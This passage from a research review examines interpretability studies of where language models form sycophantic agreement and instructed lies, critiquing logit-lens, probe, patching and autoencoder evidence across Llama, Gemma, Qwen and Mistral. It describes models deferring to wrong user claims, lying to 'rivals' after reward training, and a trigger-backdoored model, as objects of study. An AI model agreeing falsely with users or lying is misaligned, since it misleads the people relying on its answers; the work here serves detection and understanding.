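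Yao and colleagues also found that all the base models they tested, which had not yet been trained as assistants, already deferred to claims in the prompt. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) likewise traces most sycophancy to stages before models learn from human preferences. Models may therefore sometimes agree because they treat the prompt as evidence, which is not obviously lying.

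### The preference at each layer

To see where the preference changes, *When Truth Is Overridden* applies the logit lens at the answer position and reads the logits of the four letters. It then rescales them into a Decision Score for each option $x$:

$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\text{low}}}{l_{\text{high}} - l_{\text{low}} + \epsilon}$$

Here $l_x$ is the logit of option $x$, $l_{\text{high}}$ and $l_{\text{low}}$ are the highest and lowest of the four logits, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The option with the highest logit scores 1, the one with the lowest scores 0, and the others fall in between.

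The score shows the order of the options well but hides the size of the lead. Suppose the logits at an early layer are 2.03, 2.02, 2.01 and 2.00. The leading option scores 1, although it is only 1% more probable than the next. If the logits at a late layer are 18, 14, 13 and 12, the leading option also scores 1 but is about 55 times as probable as the next. Averages over many questions are more informative, because small accidental leads in early layers tend to cancel out.

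In Llama-3.1-8B, the true answer and the user's answer had similar average scores through layer 10, whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion. The two conditions separated around layers 16 to 19 of 32 (50% to 59% of the model's depth), with the correct answer scoring higher without the opinion and the user's answer scoring higher with it. The influence of the user's answer became dominant at about layer 19. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same shift at layer 22 of 28 (79%).

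The curves show that the user's opinion blocks the correct answer from forming. The paper reports that, with the opinion present, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". Its title and abstract describe this as truth being overridden, which is accurate only if "override" means that the opinion prevails over knowledge stored in the weights, not that it replaces an answer that had already formed during the forward pass.

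An average can still hide overrides on individual questions. If the true answer led at layer 15 on some questions and at layer 18 on others, but soon lost its lead each time, the average might never show a strong lead. Separate curves for the questions where the model changed its answer would help rule this out.

### A second stage, or a second measure

The paper also uses KL divergence to compare the full output distributions of the plain and opinion runs at each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the divergence stayed negligible through the middle layers and, according to the text, peaked around layer 23 (72% of the model's depth). The paper infers two stages, a shift in preference followed by a deeper change in the model's representations.

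The delay could also come from the measures. The Decision Score uses only the four letters, however improbable they are, while KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary and gives little weight to improbable tokens. Suppose the opinion swaps the probabilities of two letters, one with 70% of the four letters' total and the other with 10%. If the four letters together hold 1% of the lens's probability, the swap produces a divergence of 0.017 bits. If they hold all of it, the same swap produces 1.7 bits. A single change of preference at layer 19 would therefore show up in the divergence only later, once the letters had become likely outputs.

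The patching test is inconclusive. The researchers define the critical layer as the one where KL divergence peaks, but for this test they give it as layer 32 in Llama, not layer 23, and as layer 27 in Qwen. Pasting the plain run's state into the opinion run at that layer cut Llama's agreement by 36%. The reverse patch raised agreement in the plain run to 47%.

Layer 32 is Llama's last layer. Its state at the answer position determines the output, so pasting in that state from another run also brings in that run's answer. The 47% is close to the 46% to 49% agreement that Llama showed when users stated an opinion along with their level of expertise, as expected if the answers are copied over. The test confirms that the final state determines the answer, but it provides little evidence about where the opinion took effect.

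### When the opinion arrives

Patching at every layer gives a better answer. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) patched every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They kept only science and medicine questions that the model answered correctly without a user's opinion and incorrectly with one. They also required the model to keep choosing the correct answer after they moved it to a different letter, which screens out lucky guesses and habits such as favouring B.

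They first applied the logit lens to the four letters. In Llama, the probability of each letter stayed near the chance level of 25% up to layer 16. After that, it rose sharply for the correct letter in the plain run and for the user's letter in the opinion run. Even without an opinion, the correct letter's probability was only 23% at layer 16, so there was no established answer yet for an opinion to override.

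Chen and colleagues then patched the plain run's state at the answer position into two other runs. One included the user's opinion, and the other had no opinion but swapped the labels of two options, so that the output letter changed without deception. In the run with swapped labels, patches before layer 17 had almost no effect, and patching at layer 17 (53% depth) abruptly restored the original letter. In the opinion run, the effect began around layer 12 (38%).

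The opinion therefore reached the answer position about five layers before the model retrieved an answer there. Much of it came through a few attention heads. In Llama, restoring the outputs of four heads to their values from the plain run cut the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

These heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's choice rather than the answer itself. When Chen and colleagues pasted a head's output into an unrelated question, it raised the probability of the original wrong answer only about a fifth as much as the output of a later head that retrieves the answer did. This would explain why the logit lens shows nothing at layer 12, since a pointer such as "the option the user named" need not resemble any letter.

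*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible mechanism for longer persuasive passages. In Llama-3, head 24 of layer 17 had by far the largest effect on the choice. It copies whichever option it attends to, and a successful passage redirects its attention to the wrong one. The head's output then switches abruptly from the pattern for the correct option to the pattern for the wrong one.

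### Evidence for erasure

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, conclude the opposite, that the cue erases a correct answer the model already has. They gave models medical exam questions and added a cue after the answer options, such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B." When the physician endorsed a wrong answer, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to 15%. It fell far less when the same cue came from a first-year medical student. *When Truth Is Overridden* had found that users' claims to expertise changed agreement by at most 4.4%. Joswin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their using recognised professional roles that match the subject of the question.

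They define the takeover as the first layer from which the hinted answer stays at least five percentage points ahead of the correct one. This was layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B (53% of the model's depth), layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B (67%) and layer 29 in Qwen3-8B (81%). They also trained probes to predict the correct letter from activations in runs without a hint, then tested them on runs with one. On questions where the physician's hint changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after layer 28. This is well below the 25% expected by chance, so the probes were consistently picking the wrong letter rather than guessing.

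This result could occur without erasure. When the model answers a question correctly without a hint, the correct letter is also the letter it is about to output, so a probe can learn to read either one. When the hint changes the answer, the two letters differ, and a probe that reads the upcoming output will score close to zero. The layers also fit blocking at least as well as an override. The hinted answer takes over at layer 17 in Llama and layer 28 in Gemma, the same layers where Chen and colleagues first saw the correct letter rise clearly above chance in runs without an opinion. An override would need at least a few layers between the correct letter's rise and the hinted answer's takeover.

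A hint that follows the question and the options cannot change their activations, because attention heads copy only from earlier positions. Whatever the model has computed there about the right answer remains, so any loss must occur at the hint or after it. But an opinion that comes before the question, as in *When Truth Is Overridden*, can affect how the model processes every option.

Generic pushback comes closer to an override. Chen and colleagues let Llama answer correctly and then had the user reply, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Most of the heads that mattered were different from those that carry a stated opinion. Several of them strongly encoded the original correct answer, which suggests that they work by suppressing it. But the heads could be reading that answer from earlier in the conversation, so the result doesn't show that the model recomputed it in its middle layers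 and then discarded it.

### Heads shared with lying

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that the model does register the user's mistake. The prompts give an answer to a trivia question and ask "Am I correct?", so the model only has to judge the claim, not produce the true answer. It could detect that Sydney is wrong as Australia's capital without Canberra ever ranking first. Evidence that the model detects the mistake is therefore compatible with the finding that the true answer never ranks first.

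Pandey ranks attention heads by how much their output changes between two kinds of prompt. For head $h$, the score is

$$w_h = \left\lVert W_O^h \left(\bar{v}_h^{+} - \bar{v}_h^{-}\right) \right\rVert_2$$

The two $\bar{v}$ terms are the head's average outputs on each kind of prompt, and $W_O^h$ converts them into what the head adds to the residual stream. The bars around the expression give the length of the resulting vector. The sycophancy ranking compares wrong user beliefs with right ones. The factual ranking compares false statements with true ones, without any user opinion. The third ranking compares instructions to lie with instructions to be honest.

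For a model with $N$ heads, Pandey took the top $\sqrt{N}$ from each ranking, so two unrelated lists would share about one head by chance. Across twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the sycophancy and factual lists shared between 40% and 87% of their heads, with a median of 67%. Pandey ran the comparison with instructed lying on seven models.

| Model | Heads per list | Sycophancy and factual | Sycophancy and instructed lying |
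|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 15 | 13 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 | 16 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 | 25 | 25 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 24 | 11 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 23 | 20 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 40 | 16 | 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72 | 51 | 26 |

All of these overlaps are well above chance, but in every model except Qwen3-8B, sycophancy shares fewer heads with lying than with plain fact-checking. The overlap also depends on the task requiring a judgment of correctness. When Pandey replaced the factual task in Gemma-2-2B with one that didn't, the number of shared heads fell from 13 to 5.

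Silencing the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on factual statements went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference and not knowledge. At the least, they make Gemma less likely to agree with a mistaken user.

The result doesn't establish what happened in the 28% of cases where Gemma agreed before the intervention. The ranking averages over all prompts with a wrong opinion, and Gemma rejected most of those opinions, so the signal that marks a claim as wrong could come mainly from the cases where Gemma disagreed. Evidence that Gemma detects the mistake and agrees anyway would require the signal to appear just as clearly in the cases where it agrees. Chen and colleagues raise a related objection, that comparing right with wrong opinions is likely to find heads that track truthfulness rather than heads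 that carry the opinion.

The shared heads also do not have the same effect in every model. Qwen3-8B initially agreed with every wrong user, and silencing its shared heads lowered agreement by 61 percentage points. Its factual accuracy stayed at 50%, which is chance level on a balanced true-or-false test, so it had little room to fall.

Training can make a model agree with mistaken users less often while keeping most of the overlap between its sycophancy and factual lists of heads. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with mistaken users 39% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base weights but newer assistant training, did so 3.5% of the time. Its two lists still shared 51 of 72 heads, compared with 57 for Llama-3.1-70B.

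Two tasks can also use the same heads without those heads carrying the same information. Pandey tested agreement on matters of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, where there is no fact to detect. In five models, many of the same heads ranked highly, but the direction of their combined signal was almost perpendicular to the one for factual correctness, with a cosine below 0.14 in absolute value (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular). For sycophancy and factual evaluation, the average cosine over the top heads ranged from 0.43 to 0.81, depending on the model.

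Two behaviours can use the same heads but differ in direction. This may partly explain a conflict with *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026), which reports only limited overlap between the direction for sycophancy and previously identified directions for truth. Pandey also attributes the conflict to differences in prompt format.

### The peak in small models

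In an appendix, Pandey tests directly whether a model detects a user's error and later overrides that detection. Pandey used the logit lens on 200 pairs of prompts per model to measure the log-odds of the model's answer token over its opposite at each layer. Pandey then averaged these separately for trials in which the model resisted a wrong user and trials in which it agreed, and subtracted the average for agreement from the average for resistance. A gap that peaks in the middle layers and then shrinks counts as a sign of an override.

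| Model | Layers | Largest gap | Where | Final gap | Peak above final | Layers that pass the shuffle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 20.12 | Layer 19 (73%) | 8.87 | 127% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 6.60 | Layer 30 (94%) | 3.49 | 89% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 1.86 | Layer 80 (100%) | 1.86 | 0% | 31% |

For the shuffle test, Pandey randomly reassigned the labels "resisted" and "agreed" 1,000 times. A layer passes if its real gap exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. Passing shows that the two groups of trials differ at that layer, but not that the curve has a meaningful peak.

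The gap is a poor test for an override because it combines two groups of trials that should be examined separately. In the invented figures below, positive log-odds mean that correcting the user is more likely than agreeing, and negative log-odds mean the reverse.

| Invented pattern | Middle: resisted | Middle: agreed | Middle gap | End: resisted | End: agreed | End gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
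| Weak override | +22 | +2 | 20 | +6 | −3 | 9 |
| No override | +12 | −8 | 20 | +5 | −4 | 9 |
| Strong override | +10 | +9 | 1 | +6 | −3 | 9 |

The first two patterns produce the same gaps, close to those in Gemma-2-2B, but of the two, only the first has the model favouring the correction before it agrees with the user. In the third, the correction leads strongly in both groups until the later layers, and the gap has no peak in the middle. A peak is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an override. The curve for the trials in which the model agreed would show whether an override occurred, at least as far as the lens can detect one.

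### The missing peak in Llama-3.1-70B

Pandey interprets the missing peak as an override spread over many layers. Consistent with this, replacing the output of Llama-3.1-70B's 57 shared heads with their averages raised agreement by only 3.5 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from the effect of altering random heads. Other components may have compensated for the loss, but redundancy among heads doesn't show that the model first favoured the truth.

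The larger model may also have no override, with the cue affecting the judgment from the start, as it seems to in Llama-3.1-8B. Or the logit lens may fail to detect the override. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap was close to zero at most layers, which could mean that the two groups of trials were alike or that their difference wasn't yet in a form the lens could decode. A tuned lens would help separate these explanations, and so would patching at every layer, as Chen and colleagues did for smaller models.

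Three models are also too few to establish a trend with size. If size made no difference, there would still be a one in six chance of the peak shrinking steadily from the smallest model to the largest. The models come from three different developers, so differences in architecture and training could equally explain the pattern. Mistral's peak is only two layers below the output, far from the middle of the stack. Lens readings of Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions already show no lead for the correct answer, so the flat curve may have more to do with the Llama family than with size. Pandey's collection includes Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and running the same analysis on all three would test the trend within one family.

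## What probes find about truth and intent to lie at each depth

Studies of lying have trained linear probes to predict one of three labels: whether the statement is true, which answer the model will give, or whether the prompt asks for a lie. A peak in probe accuracy at layer 14, for example, means something different for each label.

### Three labels for the same lie

Suppose a model judges statements as true or false and always does what the prompt asks.

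| Statement | Prompt | Truth label | Answer label | Instruction label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is Australia's capital | Honest | True | "True" | Honest |
| Sydney is Australia's capital | Honest | False | "False" | Honest |
| Canberra is Australia's capital | Lying | True | "False" | Lying |
| Sydney is Australia's capital | Lying | False | "True" | Lying |

Under honest prompts, the truth and answer labels are identical, so the training data can't show which one a probe has learned. This ambiguity affected the probes of Joswin and colleagues. On lying prompts, a probe trained on honest ones will classify every statement correctly if it learned the truth and incorrectly if it learned the answer.

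Training on lying prompts alone doesn't help. The two labels are exact opposites there, so a truth probe is just an answer probe with its weights reversed, and both have the same accuracy at every layer. Only a training set with both kinds of prompt separates them. If true, "True" and honest count as +1 and their opposites as −1, every row of the table satisfies

$$\text{answer} = \text{truth} \times \text{instruction}$$

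and, equally, truth = answer × instruction. A weighted sum can't reproduce a product like this. A linear probe that recovers the truth in all four cases therefore needs more than separate signals for the answer and the instruction.

Jayabahu calls the ambiguity of honest training data "perfect aliasing" and demonstrates it in his secret-bit game, where a model should be truthful to allies and lie to rivals. He scores probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random case of one class above a random case of the other. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe gets the order backwards every time.

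After training with rewards for lying to rivals, Gemma-2-9B lied to them on every trial. The truth was still recoverable from its last-layer activations on those trials, where a truth probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000. A probe trained only on ally trials scored 0.006 on the same activations, but this doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The probe trained on both kinds of trial also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

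The ally-trained probe identifies the truth correctly in earlier layers but gives reversed readings in later ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 1.000 at layers 10 to 13 of 32 (31% to 41% depth) and 0.000 by layer 18 (56%). In one run of Gemma, it fell to 0.354 at layer 26 of 42 (62%) and to 0.008 one layer later. Jayabahu notes that Mallen and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in models fine-tuned to answer wrongly in certain contexts, where middle-layer probes usually gave the correct answer and later ones sometimes followed the output. The reversal seems to mark where the answer the model is about to give outweighs the truth along the probe's direction, not where the truth disappears.

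However, the prompt in this game states the secret bit, so the mixed probe may just be detecting a copy of it. In Gemma, that probe already scored 1.000 by layer 4. Jayabahu therefore built a version in which the model has to infer the bit, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues. In that version, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 (38% depth) and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers. This is closer to a model working out an answer and then lying about it, but the models did not lie reliably. Reward training never produced a model that lied selectively about an inferred bit, and instructed models lied on only 55% and 64% of rival trials in two runs.

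### When truth becomes readable

Probes distinguished true from false statements most accurately in the middle layers in every model and dataset that Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) tested in *How Context Shapes Truth*. But a probe can score well much earlier without detecting truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." The probes were nearly perfect on these sentences from layer 4 (13% depth). But on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia," the probes from layers 4 to 10 labeled almost all the true sentences false and the false ones true.

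One explanation is that the early layers represent whether a city and a country go together but don't yet reflect the "not". Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation came from a direction that reverses under negation and how much came from a general direction that doesn't. The reversing direction dominated at layer 7, the two were about equal at layer 12 (38%), and the general direction dominated in the middle layers. A study of lying that used only sentences without negation could therefore locate the model's representation of truth about eight layers too early.

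The depth also depends on the question. For sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", the probes scored only about 0.65 at layer 12 and peaked much later. Statements that required counting cities in a list also became readable late. A lie about a sum may therefore form later than a lie about a capital city simply because the truth is available later. Comparing the depths of two kinds of lie requires using the same questions for both.

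When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the truth direction was almost perpendicular to the one for the statements alone. A probe trained on bare statements could therefore fail on a lying prompt because the format changed, whether or not the model lies.

### Instructed lies in Llama and Gemma

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long and colleagues compared three prompts. One described an honest assistant that must be truthful, one described only an assistant, and one described a dishonest assistant that must assess each statement incorrectly. At every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, they trained a separate probe for each prompt to predict "True" or "False" from the last position before the answer. The peaks already mentioned, around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma, appeared under all three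 prompts.

Long and colleagues infer from this that the factual signal survives under all three prompts, and that later layers produce the lie by shifting the logits toward the opposite token. They acknowledge that probes can't prove this causally. But the labels are a more basic problem, because a probe trained only on lying prompts may be detecting the truth, the answer or both. If it detects the answer at layer 14, the lie has already formed there and isn't a late change, but if it detects the truth, the accuracy peak doesn't show when the answer changes.

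They also argue that a single boundary in the middle layers predicts the answer under all three prompts. Since they trained a new probe for each prompt, good accuracy under all three doesn't establish that the boundary was the same. In one of Jayabahu's tests, two probes, one trained on a particular wording of the instruction to lie and one trained on a reference wording, were both perfect on held-out ally trials. On the same rival trials, the first scored 0.080 and the second 0.986.

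This also weakens the matching peaks as evidence that a lie takes no more layers than an honest answer, because the probes may have detected the truth in both cases. Testing the probes trained on the truthful prompt on the deceptive one would be more informative. Accuracy would be above 50% at layers where a probe mainly detected the truth, and below 50% where it mainly detected the coming answer.

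Many of the models that Long and colleagues tested did not lie reliably. The table gives the percentage of plain statements that each model judged correctly. A model that always followed the deceptive prompt would score close to 0% under it.

| Model | Truthful prompt | Deceptive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 10% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 16% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94% | 60% |
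| Llama-3.1-70B | 99% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 92% |

Mistral-7B hardly lied. Gemma-2-2B scored between 49% and 57% on every dataset under the deceptive prompt, which may mean that it gave the same word almost every time rather than lying about half the statements. Jayabahu found this in two of his models, which appeared to lie about 50% of the time but always reported the same bit to rivals. Splitting Gemma's results by whether the statement was true would show whether it did the same.

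Choosing Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B for the probes was therefore sensible, but Gemma still gave the correct answer for 44% of negated statements when the prompt asked for lies. The paper describes the probes' target both as the model's output and as the output the prompt asked for, and these differ whenever the model doesn't follow the instruction. Those cases could be useful because they are the only ones under the lying prompt in which the model's answer matches the truth. Training a probe on the model's actual output and testing it on enough of these cases could help separate the truth from the model's answer.

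### Sparse autoencoders and the shift in the middle layers

Long and colleagues also compared the prompts using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature, and $a_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. Most of the $a_i$ are zero for any given input. For Llama, the dictionary has about 128,000 features at each layer, but the residual stream has only 4,096 numbers per position. Researchers hope single features will be easier to interpret than single numbers in the stream.

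Long and colleagues averaged the features over a dataset under each prompt and measured how far apart the averages were. The truthful and neutral averages stayed close throughout, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. In Llama, the deceptive average moved sharply away from the truthful one at about layers 10 to 15 (31% to 47% of the model's depth). The difference was largest at layer 16 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma.

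A shift this early fits poorly with the idea that lying is a late change in token selection, but doesn't refute it. If half the statements are true, an obedient model answers "True" half the time under both prompts, so the choice of answer mostly cancels out of the averages, leaving largely the effect of the instruction. The model could encode the instruction to lie by layer 16 and choose the false answer either there or many layers later.

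The shift could also partly reflect vocabulary, since one prompt contains "honest", "truthful" and "correctly" and the other "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly". Jayabahu's work provides a partial check in the same Llama model. He worded the instruction to lie to rivals in fifteen ways and measured how far each rewording moved the activations just before the answer. The instruction was also in the prompt on ally trials, where it didn't apply. Through layer 12, rewording had about the same effect on ally and rival trials. From layer 16 on, it had a larger effect on rival trials for all fourteen alternatives to the reference wording.

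The instruction began to have a separate effect on the trials it applied to somewhere between layers 12 and 16 (38% to 50%), but he measured only every fourth layer, so the exact layer is unknown. This range overlaps with the shift Long and colleagues found, which suggests that the shift involves applying the instruction as well as registering its words.

Their claims about individual features have less support. At layer 16, the features that differed most between prompts were active almost only under the truthful prompt, while at layer 32 they were active mainly under the deceptive one. Long and colleagues suggest that the middle-layer features suppress the truth and the later ones strengthen the lie, but they did not change any feature to see whether the answer changed. They also applied autoencoders trained on the base version of Llama to its chat version. Another reason for caution is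 that in *The Secret Agenda* (2025), features that an automatic system had labelled as related to deception failed tests of whether they activated during deception and whether steering with them affected it.

### A truth direction that reverses

Lying in Llama-2-7b-chat went through the three stages described earlier. Honest and lying prompts separated first, then true and false statements did, and by about layer 19 (59% depth) the direction between true and false had reversed under the lying prompt. *Interpretability of LLM Deception* (Yang and Buzsaki, 2024) found these stages in 20 chat models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. How far a model progressed through the third stage predicted whether it could lie.

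An earlier blog version of this work, *Deception and Jailbreak Sequence*, explains how to measure the reversal using two vectors at each layer, one from the honest prompt and one from the lying prompt. Each vector is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. The measure is the cosine between the two vectors, which is −1 if they point in opposite directions. The post concludes from the reversal in Llama that the model first works out the correct answer and then inverts it.

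The truth signal need not be inverted for the vectors to reverse. Suppose that the difference between true and false statements has two perpendicular parts, a truth signal of strength $t$ and an answer signal of strength $a$. Switching from honesty to lying reverses only the answer signal, so the cosine between the honest and lying vectors is

$$\cos = \frac{t^2 - a^2}{t^2 + a^2}$$

If $t$ is 3 and $a$ is 1, the cosine is 0.8. If $t$ stays at 3 and $a$ grows to 9, the cosine becomes −0.8, so the vectors point in mostly opposite directions even though the truth signal has not changed. The cosine crosses zero at the layer where the answer signal becomes stronger than the truth signal. This would fit Jayabahu's finding that an honest-trained probe reverses partway through the layers while the truth remains readable to the end.

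In the small 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, which never lied, the two vectors stayed nearly parallel through the last layer. We would expect this at the last layer of any model that gives the same answers under both prompts, because the final state has to produce those answers. Using the last layer's cosine to predict whether a model lies is therefore close to just describing its behaviour. The post also tried only one form of prompt, so the model might have lied with another.

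Llama-2-7b-chat is more informative. Its vectors reversed even though its lies often began with a stage direction instead of "true" or "false", so the reversal can't simply reflect the next token. It may reflect an answer the model gives a few tokens later.

### The same signs without a lie

Some of these patterns also appear when a model has no instruction to lie and no answer to choose. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) wrote 300 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect one-token answer. One asks which number to dial for an ambulance in the United States. The correct answer is 911, and the incorrect one is 999, the British number. He appended each answer to the question himself and compared the model's activations at the answer token.

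He trained probes to distinguish correct from incorrect answers and used a logit lens to compare the probabilities of the two answer tokens at each layer. For runs with the incorrect answer, the last two columns below give the smallest share of the two tokens' combined probability that went to the correct token.

| Model | Peak probe accuracy | Depth of peak | Accuracy at last layer | Lowest share for correct token | Depth of lowest share |
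|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 85% | 35% | 76% | 8% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 82% | 47% | 75% | 8% | 91% |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 79% | 21% | 72% | 32% | 88% |

The probe peaks for Llama and Mistral are near those that Long and colleagues found for instructed lies. Marín also found that correct and incorrect answers moved the activations by almost the same distance, within 3%, but in increasingly different directions up to the middle layers.

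Marín interprets the correct token's low share as active suppression of the right answer. But when he appended the correct answer, its share rose to between 77% and 90%. In both cases, the later layers favoured the token the model had just read. The lens at that position shows predictions for the next token, and a text that has just mentioned 999 may be more likely to repeat it than to mention 911. Repetition could therefore explain much of the apparent suppression.

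A fourth model, Qwen2-1.5B, stayed at chance on the probe and lens measures, but its probe result came from only one valid layer, so the measurement may have failed. Marín suggests that models below a certain size lack this kind of factual processing, which may seem to fit the small Qwen model that never lied. The next smallest model did show the effects, though it had only 0.1 billion more parameters. It came from another family, and Marín notes that architecture could explain the difference.

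Another kind of comparison keeps the wrong answers the same and varies whether the model learned the right ones. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) compares a model trained to answer honestly unless a trigger appears with a model trained to give the same wrong answers without any honest training, and reports an internal signature that distinguishes them. The wrongness of the output can't explain this signature, but the difference in training might. Repeating the comparison at each layer, with and without the trigger, could help locate where a knowing lie diverges from an ordinary error.

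## What happens to the lie when layers and attention heads are changed

Researchers use interventions to test whether the lie depends on the information that probes find in a layer. If they change something partway through a run in which the model would have lied, and it tells the truth instead, the lie depended on what they changed. The later layers could still copy the instruction to lie from earlier in the prompt, but that was not enough to produce the lie.

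Two studies have used interventions to look for the layers responsible for instructed lies. One had a large model judge statements as true or false, and the other had a small model answer open questions.

### Making a large model lie in one token

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo studied Llama-2-70b-chat, which has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. They took true and false statements on six topics and kept only those that a much smaller model, Llama-2-7b-chat, classified correctly with a probability above 85%. They wanted only easy statements, so that a wrong answer would reflect the instruction to lie rather than ignorance.

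When told to lie about a true statement, the model usually answered "False" straight away, but when the statement was false, it tended to start with filler, such as "That's simple!", before claiming that the statement was true. A test that checks only the next token would miss those lies. Campbell and colleagues therefore wrote the start of the reply themselves, for example "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely", so that the next token had to be the verdict. With the best prompts, the model answered correctly more than 95% of the time when told to be honest and often less than 5% of the time when told to lie.

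Campbell and colleagues trained a linear probe on the output of each attention head at the last position to predict whether the statement was true. In the early and middle layers, many probes trained on honest prompts also worked on lying prompts, some with about 90% accuracy. After about layer 23 (29% depth), the accuracy of many dropped to as low as 10%, and the weights of probes trained on honest prompts pointed in nearly the opposite direction to those of probes trained on lying prompts. They suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then negates the result around layers 19 to 23.

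The probes can't establish this, because the truth and the coming answer can't be told apart on honest prompts, as Jayabahu showed. The later heads may carry only the answer, while the truth remains readable elsewhere. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that the flipping signal could represent truth, intent or the answer token.

### Restoring the truth with five layers

The patching experiment copied the attention heads' outputs from five consecutive layers of the honest run into the lying run at the last 25 token positions. Patching layers 19 to 23 (24% to 29% of the model's depth) raised the lying model's accuracy from 2% to 63%.

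Only the last 13 points of that rise are clearly more than damage could produce. On a balanced true-or-false test, a patch that merely scrambled the lying run would raise accuracy to about 50%. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that indiscriminate damage can look like recovery because it makes the model less confident in its wrong answer.

The results for individual heads are stronger. Using 50 statements about science, Campbell and colleagues patched all 320 heads in the five layers except one, and repeated this for every head. Leaving out a head lowered accuracy for 46 of them. Patching only those 46, which are 0.9% of the heads in the model, raised accuracy on the full set of science statements to 83%, compared with 64% when all 320 were patched. Some of the other heads apparently pushed the model away from the true answer even in their honest state. The search probably also missed some heads,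 because it could detect a head only if leaving it out changed at least one of the 50 verdicts.

They tested the same 46 heads on the other topics, patching in both directions. In the table, "truth restored" is the share of the gap between the honest and lying runs that closes when honest outputs are patched into the lying run, and "truth lost" is the share that closes when lying outputs are patched into the honest run.

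| Topic | Honest accuracy | Lying accuracy | Lying run with honest heads | Truth restored | Honest run with lying heads | Truth lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 96.2% | 4.4% | 83.0% | 86% | 19.5% | 84% |
| Cities | 83.9% | 4.5% | 68.8% | 81% | 48.2% | 45% |
| Companies | 98.4% | 3.1% | 72.1% | 72% | 9.3% | 93% |
| Animals | 89.9% | 5.1% | 63.5% | 69% | 13.1% | 91% |
| Inventions | 81.1% | 19.7% | 40.2% | 33% | 35.4% | 74% |
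| Chemical elements | 64.8% | 15.1% | 46.0% | 62% | 40.0% | 50% |

The patch restored most of the lost accuracy on chemical elements, since it reached 46% and the model scored only 65% on them when it was trying to be honest. Inventions are the real exception, but the topic doesn't fully explain why. With a different instruction to lie and a different scripted opening, the same heads raised accuracy to 89% on inventions and 91% on chemical elements, close to the honest scores for that opening. How well the heads transfer therefore depends on the wording of the prompt as well as the subject.

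### Reversed early, written late

The 46 heads have almost no direct effect on the output. Campbell and colleagues found that attention layers before layer 40 added very little directly to the verdict, and that layers 45 to 75 added most.

The heads in layers 19 to 23 must therefore work by changing what later layers receive. By layer 23, the model has computed something that determines whether the verdict will be true or false, but the attention layers that write most of the verdict begin more than 20 layers later, so a logit lens could make this lie look like a late decision.

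Campbell and colleagues also removed the linearly readable information about whether a statement was true. They did this in five layers at a time, at the last 15 positions, under both honest and lying prompts. Accuracy changed most when they removed it from layers 19 to 23 and from layers 25 to 29. These layers evidently handle information about truth, which the model needs for honest answers as well as lies. They may be where the model combines that information with the instruction, but the experiment doesn't show that they are specific to lying or that the reversal is complete by layer 23.

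### The positions before the answer

All these results depend on patching 25 token positions. When Campbell and colleagues patched the 46 heads only at the last position, where the model answers, accuracy on the science statements rose from 4.4% to just 8.8%.

| Positions patched | Accuracy of the lying model |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4% |
| Last 1 | 8.8% |
| Last 5 | 35.2% |
| Last 10 | 35.2% |
| Last 15 | 70.4% |
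| Last 20 | 81.1% |
| Last 25 | 83.0% |

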